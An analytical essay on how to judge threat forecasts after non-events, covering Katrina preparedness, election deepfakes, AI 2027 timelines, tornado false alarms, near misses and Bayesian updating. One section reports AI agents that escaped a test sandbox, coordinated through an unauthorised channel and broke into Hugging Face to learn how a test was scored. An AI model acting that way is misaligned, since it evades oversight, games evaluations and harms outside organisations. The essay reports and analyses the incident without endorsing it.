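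Spending on preparedness grew sharply. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about $11 billion in grants to state and local governments for fiscal years 2002 to 2005. In a separate report in July 2005, GAO found that funding for first responders emphasised terrorism, although they could also use it for other hazards.

Eric Holdeman, an emergency manager in King County, Washington, said in the Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* that before 2001 his office spent 75% of its planning, training and exercise time on natural hazards, mostly earthquakes, and that the share had since fallen. David Liebersbach, who led a national association of emergency managers, told Congress in April 2005 that putting so much emphasis on terrorism could severely hamper the response to more likely events such as natural disasters. According to History News Network, he and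 his colleagues repeated the warning to the head of Homeland Security about two weeks before Hurricane Katrina.

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast at the end of August and killed more than 1,000 people. None of the 12 attacks in the scenarios had happened by then. Police and intelligence agencies may have averted some, the chance of an attack in any given year may always have been small, or the planners may have overestimated the terrorists' abilities. These explanations are very hard to decide between because much of the evidence is secret and no similar country ignored the threat, which would have allowed a comparison.

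It is also uncertain how much the emphasis on terrorism damaged the response to Hurricane Katrina. In *A Failure of Initiative*, a congressional report on the hurricane, emergency managers on the Gulf Coast say that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had become less capable since joining the Department of Homeland Security. But the report also describes damage so extensive that it placed extraordinary demands on the federal system, so a stronger agency might have struggled too.

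Preparing for one kind of disaster can help with another. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted first responders to have were similar for terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. A team that can evacuate a city after a chemical attack has many of the skills it needs to evacuate one before a flood. The terrorism budget could therefore have paid for much of what New Orleans needed. The local managers complained more about lost training time, paperwork and experienced staff leaving than about buying the wrong equipment.

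Officials had slowly begun to correct the balance before the hurricane. President Bush ordered an approach covering all hazards in 2003. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that the department agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, after first responders complained. After Katrina, Congress made larger changes, and in 2006 it returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA. The hurricane scenario had been on the list all along, so listing a mundane or familiar hazard in a threat model does little good unless someone gives it time and money.

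### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many people feared a flood of deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI, usually to show a person doing or saying something they did not. In January, the World Economic Forum's yearly survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and 53% of respondents included AI-generated misinformation among the risks they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024.

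A real case seemed to confirm it that same month, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

Researchers who later counted election deepfakes found relatively few. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined cases that WIRED had collected worldwide. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by editing real footage or hiring an impressionist. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases during the UK election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made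 up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

These counts are incomplete because researchers cannot easily see what people share in private messages, and a convincing fake may never reach a fact-checker. They also don't measure influence, and a single recording released the night before a close election could matter more than a thousand obvious fakes. Still, a flood of fakes would be hard to miss, and researchers using three different methods did not find one.

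Kapoor and Narayanan believe the prediction was wrong because misinformation was limited by how many people wanted to believe it, not by how hard it was to produce. A miscaptioned photograph can satisfy that demand as well as an expensive fake. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, cheaper tools will not make much difference in later elections either.

Precautions may have helped too. Several American states passed laws on political deepfakes, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. But people could use other image generators, so many of the refusals probably didn't prevent a fake. The prediction might also have been early, since the tools keep improving. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the counts in later elections and see whether the share of convincing, deceptive fakes rises.

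Concern about AI and elections persisted, but some of it moved from fake recordings to persuasion in conversation. AI companies responded differently. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, five months after the US election, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation later that year. Other people worried more that deepfakes let liars dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

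Sexual deepfakes of private individuals also received more attention. By January 2026, Irish minister Niamh Smyth was criticising the social network X because its own chatbot created what she called "shocking, outrageous images". The harm to each victim is severe, but it happens to one person at a time and isn't tied to an event, like an election, that would draw attention to it.

### The moving dates of AI 2027

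In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. In it, AI systems learn to write software without human help in 2027 and then to do AI research, so each generation builds a more capable one. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills all humans by mid-2030 and another in which governments limit its development and humanity survives.

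The authors had called 2027 the "most likely" year, and many readers thought this meant the event would probably happen then. These are different claims. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and puts half the total probability after 2029. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that the event will happen in another year or never.

By early January 2026, the authors had pushed their predicted dates later. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in 2034. They gave no new date for human extinction. Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that their forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it.

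In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. The group was grading its own work, but many of the predictions were specific enough for critics to check.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace explains only part of a delay until the early 2030s. If the scenario allowed about two years from publication to autonomous coding, the slower pace would stretch that to about three years and move the date to 2028. The rest of the delay must have other causes, including the gap between the published scenario and what its authors already expected.

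The forecasts became earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI's "time horizon" doubles about every 4 to 4.5 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. If autonomous coding requires ten more doublings, it is five years away if each doubling takes six months, but three years and four months away if each takes four months.

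So far, "early" describes the prediction better than "wrong", but it is too soon to be confident, because as of October 2026 the year in the title has not begun. AI systems have continued to improve at the kinds of task the scenario depends on, although in the first year they improved more slowly than it predicted. Some critics treated the January revision as a failed prophecy, but it changed a forecast whose date had not yet passed.

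But calling a prediction "early" can also become a permanent excuse, because no outcome will ever count against authors who can move the date whenever it gets close. The 2025 predictions are valuable because they concern nearer events and their error has been measured. The later steps, in which AI improves itself very quickly and then defeats human control, have not been tested this way, and good predictions about benchmark scores are only indirect evidence for them.

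The revision produced no agreed change in priorities. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's view that a later date gives people more time to act. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI forecasts, had already dismissed the scenario as fiction, and eWeek reports his view that such stories distract from bias, misinformation and job losses. The companies kept their ambitions. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while admitting that the company might completely fail to meet it.

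### When the remote event happened

Dismissed warnings can also come true. In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2026 AI systems attacked a real company while they were being tested.

According to Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One of the models was already on sale and the other was unreleased. OpenAI had been measuring their skill at cyberattacks, and Nolan reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR investigated the incident and concluded in August that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

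METR reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models) were supposed to be working separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Ng was talking about something much larger, and one break-in does not show that AI will try to destroy humanity. A more relevant comparison is with a judgement OpenAI made in February 2026, when outside experts said it had released a model without safeguards that its own rules required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. Five months later, newer models reportedly worked on the attack for days. OpenAI may have been right about the earlier model, but its reassurance did not stay useful for long.

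The four explanations also have counterparts when an event does happen. Sceptics may have been wrong about the danger, right about it but too slow to notice how quickly it was growing, or right that the chance was small but unlucky. None of them seems to have published a probability for an attack like this, so nobody can say how surprised they should be. About 700 agents took part, but they were communicating, so this was closer to one failure that spread than to 700 separate ones. Bad luck is therefore a more plausible explanation than it would be if the agents had failed independently.

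The damage was far below what OpenAI calls severe harm. The attack was a precursor to something worse, because the agents escaped from a closed environment, coordinated with each other and broke into another organisation. Many scenarios about losing control of AI include these steps. The agents did not show that they could resist a determined effort to shut them down, or survive for long outside the company's computers.

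Priorities changed within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models and began rewriting its safety framework. Several experts told Nolan that the existing framework should already have required a halt, because the models appeared to have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. Unlike the officials in 1976, OpenAI had written down in advance what would make it stop, but not clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether it had reached that point.

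## How do people respond to false alarms and near misses?

The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. Some people will conclude that such incidents are manageable, and others that the next one could be much worse. Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement after false alarms, which are warnings that aren't followed by a harmful event, and near misses, which are dangerous events that end well partly by chance. After either one, people have to decide how seriously to take the next warning.

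### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The false-alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If a county gets 20 warnings and tornadoes follow five of them, its ratio is 75%, about the national average.

Warnings with a high false alarm ratio can still be useful. A one-in-four chance of a tornado nearby is far above the normal risk, and going down to a basement takes little effort. But forecasters have long worried that repeated false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings.

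In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. After adjusting for other influences, such as the tornado's strength, a false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The link persisted when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But casualty records don't show who took shelter, so something other than ignored warnings could explain it. For example, storms that are hard to forecast may also be hard to escape.

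*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews with households about what people had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within weeks of each event. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with higher false alarm ratios. The estimates imply that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. If people in one county split evenly between sheltering and doing nothing, about 38% would shelter in a county whose ratio was ten points higher.

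People had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described it as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given.

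People may lose confidence in warnings without keeping count of false alarms, but the sample is too weak to show this. Everyone in a county had the same official false-alarm ratio, so the researchers were in effect comparing 17 counties, which also differed in their storms. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, which raised the local ratio and may also have given people less reason to shelter. The survey's response rate was only 11%.

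*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that more frequent false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. The researchers surveyed 4,162 residents online and matched their answers to five years of county records. The share of warnings that were false alarms averaged about 87%, but residents guessed 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the real figure. The real figure also didn't predict whether they had acted on a warning. The results are consistent with a ten-point rise in the false alarm share cutting the odds of acting by about 6%, but not with the 18% cut that Trainor and colleagues' estimates imply for protective action of any kind.

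Residents who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also prepare more. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow future warnings and 38% expected to second-guess them, though people may be wrong about how they will behave. When asked why they had not acted on a past warning, 868 people said that an earlier experience had led them to think they were not in danger.

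The casualty records are the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because they cover almost two decades of real deaths. The surveys do not show how this happens, and the larger one found no sign of it. A modest effect in some places seems plausible. Warning less often would not necessarily restore trust, because tornadoes that strike without a warning damage it too, according to research by Ripberger and colleagues that Lim and colleagues review.

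### When an escape looks like proof of safety

People learn more from a near miss than from a false alarm, because part of the dangerous sequence happened. But Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers often judge near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk a statistician would calculate. In one experiment, all the participants saw the same data on failures, and those who also read a paragraph about near misses tended to make riskier choices.

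Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of wrecking an unsecured oil rig. The rig then has a 34% chance of surviving three such storms, so three escapes are weak evidence that it is safe. The crew may still feel they have tested its safety. In Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley suggests that people protect their egos by crediting past results to their own control instead of chance.

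A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more. For example, a homeowner might hear only that the last hurricane left the house undamaged, or might also hear that it dropped a tree where the family usually parks. The detail about the tree makes it easy to imagine a death.

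A near miss can be evidence of safety or of danger, depending on what prevented the harm. If a car skids towards a wall and its brakes stop it, the driver has some evidence that the brakes work. If a snowdrift happens to stop it, the driver learns that the road is slippery but nothing about the brakes. An analyst can separate the two lessons by estimating how often cars skid and how often a skid ends in a crash. A near miss usually raises the first estimate, but it lowers the second only if whatever prevented the crash is likely to be there next time.

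The same questions apply to the attack on Hugging Face. If the damage stayed small because the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, agents with a different aim could do much more harm. If defenders limited the damage with measures that would also work against other attacks, we have more reason for confidence.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts explain their mistakes. Over almost 20 years, he asked them to forecast events and then waited for the results. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock could therefore compare their explanations with the probabilities they had given beforehand.

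He found that experts often changed their minds less than they should have. CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, lists three of their defences in its summary of his book: the timing was off, the event nearly happened, or they were unlucky. The table adds two more, with a suggested test for each.

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | Evidence from people other than the forecaster shows that a small, realistic change would have caused the event |
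| "Only the timing was off" | The steps leading to the event are still happening, and the forecaster sets a new date that can also fail |
| "It was bad luck" | The forecaster gave a probability beforehand, and the rest of their record fits such probabilities |
| "The conditions were not met" | The forecast named the conditions in advance |
| "It was the right mistake" | The forecaster had good reason beforehand to think that missing the event would cost much more than a false alarm |

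In 1995, Quebec's separatists lost a referendum on independence by about one percentage point. Someone who had predicted that Quebec would vote to leave Canada could fairly say that it almost happened. But an expert who uses this defence should also accept that a correct forecast was nearly wrong if the result was close.

In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998), experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly taken another course when those claims threatened their theories, but to accept them when they helped defend a failed forecast. Tetlock calls the first defence "I was not almost wrong" and the second "I was almost right". Both were especially common among experts who liked simple explanations and wanted questions settled.

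The bad-luck defence is easier to check when a forecaster has made many predictions. If someone gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each and seven happen, the result is consistent with accurate forecasts. If only two happen, bad luck is a poor explanation, because an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. Forecasters of catastrophes rarely have enough settled predictions for this test. They also don't need the defence if they gave the event a 5% chance, because they expected it not to happen.

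The last defence in the table can justify a decision, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. Even if Sencer and Millar were right that overreacting to swine flu in 1976 was safer than underreacting, that would not make a pandemic more likely than the evidence suggested.

Tetlock ends by considering how observers can disagree about an expert who uses close calls this way. A defender can say that one surprising result is no reason to abandon a theory that has worked well, while a critic can say that the expert will never admit an error. A single explanation from the expert rarely shows who is right, so it would be more informative to see whether the expert accepts the same excuse from opponents and whether the excuses keep changing.

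### When Prophecy Fails

The classic study of a failed prediction concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed aliens had told her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were supposed to rescue her followers before the flood. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

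*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed members of Dorothy Martin's group kept their faith after the flood she had predicted did not come. Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, and members who had avoided publicity began contacting newspapers. Leon Festinger, who co-wrote the book, used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their experience, and may reduce it by reinterpreting what happened.

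Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' newly unsealed notes. The group had sought converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor who followed Martin, had sent announcements to more than 50 editors and publishers, and Martin had tried to recruit high-school students. Her messages from the aliens told her to spread the news. So the group's later contact with newspapers was not the clear change the theory needed.

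The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to observe. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers did not arrive, Riecken dismissed her first explanation and went outside, where he asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead gave him a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and told Martin his doubts were gone, and she wrote the message about God's mercy. Another observer invented a dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation.

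Kelly's evidence on recruitment and interference is strong. His claim that the members quickly gave up their beliefs is harder to judge. The group broke up, and Martin never defended the failed prophecy in her later writings. But Kelly counts it as a recantation when Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. These statements abandon the literal prediction but also reinterpret it, much as Festinger's theory would predict.

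Kelly acknowledges that the group kept up the explanation for several days and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. In The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails*, the commentator Gulyas argues that their commitment to UFOs deepened and that flaws in the study do not refute cognitive dissonance. One commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the article, thinks Festinger's team is a better example of the theory than Martin's group, because the researchers promoted their prediction after it failed.

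People can give up part of a belief when a prediction fails and keep the rest. Martin gave up the date she had predicted but still believed in the aliens. A forecaster who withdraws a date for an AI catastrophe may similarly keep the rest of the threat model. This is reasonable if there is separate evidence for the rest, but not if the failed prediction was the only evidence for it.

Studies of other groups provide little support for the idea that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit harder. Hardyck and Braden looked for this effect in a Pentecostal group in 1962 and did not find it, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. Kelly adds that researchers who look back at failed prophecies can more easily find groups that survived than groups that disappeared. This would make persistence look more common than it is.

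### Do the findings apply to professional risk analysts?

Few of the people in these studies assess risks for a living. A household deciding whether to shelter has minutes, while an analyst may have months, written records and colleagues who disagree. Those advantages should prevent some mistakes, but an analyst's reputation and budget may depend on the threat remaining serious. Tetlock's experts are the most similar to risk analysts, since they made forecasts in their own profession. But they mostly predicted political and economic events, which, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to show who is usually right.

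According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, by 2017 tornado forecasters had responded to false alarms by adopting "a higher threshold for warning", which reduced false alarms but meant they missed more tornadoes and gave people shorter notice. Simmons saw merit in fewer false alarms. But in his work with Sutter, false alarms and shorter notice had about equal effects on casualties, so they thought forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other.

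An AI developer that judged its analysts by how many of their warnings came true would probably also get fewer warnings and miss more dangers. It would have more trouble noticing the mistake than weather forecasters do. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, so forecasters soon find out what they missed, but analysts of catastrophes might learn of a missed danger only when the catastrophe happens.

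These studies identify errors that risk analysts could make, but they don't show how often analysts make them or how large the errors are. Someone who accuses a forecaster of making excuses, or a company of ignoring a near miss, still needs evidence from what that forecaster or company said and did before and after the event.

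## How far should a non-event lower the estimate?

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists disasters that people have expected from modern technology, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation has survived, and the article concludes that demand for such predictions far exceeds the number of disasters. It is right that a catastrophe's failure to arrive is some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the catastrophe was supposed to be by now, so a decade without disaster can nearly refute one warning and hardly affect another.

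### Three safe steps

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the war in Ukraine as an example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Russia did not start a world war when the United States gave Ukraine new rocket launchers, then longer-range missiles, then fighter jets. Some commentators concluded that the people who feared escalation had been wrong.

Alexander compares two theories. Under one, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the other it has no chance. An observer starts out thinking that the theories are equally likely, and then sees three deliveries pass without an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new odds between the theories:

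*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under theory 1 ÷ chance of the evidence under theory 2)*

Under the 2% theory, the chance of three safe deliveries is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, compared with 100% under the other theory. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.94 to 1, so the observer's belief in the 2% theory falls from 50% to 48.5%. If the chance of an unsafe delivery under the dangerous theory were 90% instead, the chance of three safe ones would be 1 in 1,000, and belief in that theory would fall to about 0.1%.

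The table shows how belief in a dangerous theory falls from 50% as safe steps accumulate, if the alternative is no danger at all.

| Claimed chance of disaster per step | After 1 safe step | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | almost zero | almost zero |

A modest warning still loses credibility, though slowly, when the predicted event does not happen. The starting odds come from the observer's judgement, and Bayes' rule determines only how far they should move.

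### Whether a threat is real and when it would strike

A threat can be real even if it doesn't strike by the date a forecaster predicted. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a threat is real, and that a real one would have had a 30% chance of striking by now. In 100 such cases, 40 threats would be real and 12 of those would have struck. Of the 88 cases with no strike so far, 28 would involve a real threat. After a non-event, the analyst's estimate that the threat is real should therefore fall from 40% to about 32%.

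Precautions make the quiet less informative. If they halved the chance of a strike to 15%, only 6 of the 40 real threats would have struck. That leaves 34 real threats among 94 quiet cases, so the belief falls only to about 36%. People who forget this adjustment underrate the danger, an error known as the preparedness paradox. If the precautions were perfect, the quiet would be no evidence and the belief would stay at 40%. Choosing the size of the adjustment therefore requires separate evidence of how well the precautions worked, such as Quiggin's international comparison for the Y2K bug.

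The near-term risk from a threat can also rise while the probability that it ever happens falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this effect in searches that may fail, such as waiting for a bus that may never come. The longer the wait, the less likely the bus is to come at all, but the chance that it will come in the next minute can rise.

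Alexander's story of a cautious doctor can work the same way. A patient takes increasing doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns before each dose that it may not be safe, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. In a similar case with invented numbers, suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug becomes lethal at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely, and sees a 10% chance that all ten are safe.

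| Safe doses so far | Chance that any remaining dose is lethal | Chance that the next dose is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 6 | 78% | 20% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

After nine safe doses, the doctor should be much less sure that the drug is dangerous in this range, but more worried about the tenth dose than about any earlier one. The patient is right that the doctor's general claim looks weaker, but that isn't a good reason to take the next dose. If that dose is also safe, the doctor has to admit it.

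### Constant and rising hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. When the rate is constant and well known, periods without the event give no reason to change the estimate. Someone who has thrown a fair die ten times without a six still has a 1 in 6 chance of a six on the next throw. If we don't know the constant rate, each period without the event is evidence that it is low.

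When a risk rises over time, early safety is a poor guide to later safety. Alexander uses Fidel Castro as an example. Pundits wrongly predicted that Castro would die soon, but their mistakes were no reason to expect him to live much longer than other men his age. His chance of dying still rose each year, roughly in line with actuarial tables.

Alexander thinks AI is like the Castro and drug cases. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI models, argued that worriers had been wrong about models trained with a hundredth and then a tenth of the computing power, and should be ignored about the next size up. Alexander replies that AI will become dangerous at some level and nobody knows which, so it is worth checking at each one. He would be surprised if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500.

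Safety at one level of capability can provide almost no evidence about safety at the next. Suppose that AI models are harmless until they can escape human control, and that every model after that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. All the earlier models would be safe, but they would also be safe if AI could never cause a catastrophe, so their record cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. The useful evidence would come from models near the threshold.

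*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. In practice, they have only records without catastrophic failures, and the paper argues that they should draw conservative conclusions from them. AI developers also replace their models often, so each new model starts with a short record. For example, OpenAI's reassurance about its February 2026 model gave outsiders little information about the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

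But analysts who assume that the hazard rate rises with AI's capabilities should be able to name the ability that increases the risk and explain why existing defences would not cope. AI's abilities can grow without the danger growing, if defenders use the same abilities and learn from each generation of models. The hazard may even fall for a while, as it does when engineers fix the early faults in a new aircraft.

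### The rule of three

Sometimes analysts have no theory from which to estimate a probability, only a record in which nothing has gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule to surgeons for such cases. If none of *n* patients suffered a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 300 operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

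The 3 comes from finding the highest yearly risk that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 20 quiet years, the exact limit is 13.9%, so a disaster that strikes once every seven years on average would barely fit the record. The 3/*n* rule gives 15%, slightly too high, because 20 is below the range for which Eypasch and colleagues give the rule (*n* above 30).

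The rule is little help with the rare catastrophes in threat models. Planners would need about 30,000 years without the event, and with no relevant changes, to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of Scenario B.

An upper limit on a risk is different from an estimate of it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) discusses a particle collider in New York State that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, because a larger risk would have had effects that astronomers do not see. Kent notes that this limit is compatible with a true risk of zero, which is what current theory implies, and warns that such limits depend on theoretical assumptions. Even if the assumptions hold, the limit still allows for up to 120 expected deaths, given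 the 6 billion people alive at the time.

Analysts overstate the total risk when they add upper limits together as if they were estimates. Suppose none of ten threats has struck in 20 years. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 15% a year for each, and adding the ten limits gives 1.5 disasters a year. But the ten threats together also produced no disasters in those 20 years, so the rule's limit for all of them combined is only 15% a year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimistic limits compound in this way.

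*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts be candid rather than conservative, starting with everything they know about the danger, including evidence from outside the record of non-events, and then reporting the full range of plausible probabilities. The resulting estimate can differ a lot from the one the rule of three gives. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) combined experts' opinions with the record of five European cargo spacecraft that re-entered the atmosphere without exploding. The estimated chance of an explosion fell to 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%. The five safe re-entries alone would be consistent with a risk of up to about 45%.

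The five re-entries increased uncertainty about the spacecraft because the results partly contradicted the experts. A non-event can therefore lower an estimate while making analysts less sure of it. That seems the right reaction when the experts who supplied the original probability expected trouble that didn't occur.

### Estimates that move in a predictable direction

An analyst who takes a threat seriously may expect to become slightly less worried almost every year. As with the uncertain probability of Scenario B, this is no reason to lower the estimate in advance, because a small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall. If the analyst thinks a threat is 40% likely to be real and that a real one has a 5% chance of striking each year, there is a 98% chance of a quiet year, which would lower the estimate to 38.8%, and a 2% chance of a strike, which would raise it to 100%.

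Worry can also rise predictably. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that developers will build AI systems more capable than people by 2040, and a 5% chance that such systems would then cause a catastrophe. If the risk is zero without these systems, the overall risk is 3%. There is a 60% chance that this estimate will rise to 5% when the systems appear, and it would start to fall only after they had operated safely for some time. In the years before they arrive, a person can become more worried even though a catastrophe remains unlikely.

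People should see at most a 1 in 2 chance that their estimate of a risk will ever double, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should therefore see at most a 6% chance of ever putting it at 50%. If they are fairly sure that an impressive new model would frighten them into saying 50%, then 3% is already too low. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster should see at most a 2% chance of their confidence ever falling to 50%.

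These limits can help analysts find mistakes in their current estimate, but they are a poor reason to keep an earlier one. An analyst who moves from 0.1% to 10% may have seen little new evidence and simply realised that 0.1% was careless, and keeping the lower number to look consistent would be worse than changing it.

### When the defence of caution stops working

Alexander limits his argument, which could otherwise protect almost any alarmist. He imagines Penny Panic, who warns at every election that a Republican victory will lead to dictatorship, even though earlier Republican victories did not. Unlike a drug, which must become toxic at some dose, dictatorship doesn't have to become more likely at each election until it is certain. Alexander therefore treats the chance as fixed unless new evidence arrives, and says that listeners should lose trust in Penny according to the odds she gave.

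Suppose a listener puts the chance of a dictatorship at 0.00001% per term and Penny puts it at 90%. If the listener thinks both views are equally likely to be right, the combined estimate is about 45%. After three terms without one, it should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, the same three terms would hardly have affected her credibility.

A forecaster who dislikes being wrong therefore has an incentive to give a low number, or to say only that something "could" happen. A low number is still useful because outcomes can count for or against it. If the disaster happens, someone who said 2% deserves far more credit than someone who said 0.01%, while fifty steps without a disaster would count noticeably against the 2%. A warning that something "could" happen fits every outcome, so it can't be wrong and earns no credit if the disaster happens.

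This limit also applies to warnings about AI. Alexander doesn't name anyone who gave a probability that the weaker models would be dangerous, so neither he nor the bill's opponents can calculate how much trust the worriers should have lost. He also claims that danger is inevitable. It was safe to predict that AI would be able to hack important systems, and the attack on Hugging Face supports that prediction, but it doesn't follow that AI must kill millions of people at some level of capability. That may never happen, and each time AI safely passes a level that looked dangerous, we should think it slightly more likely that it never will.

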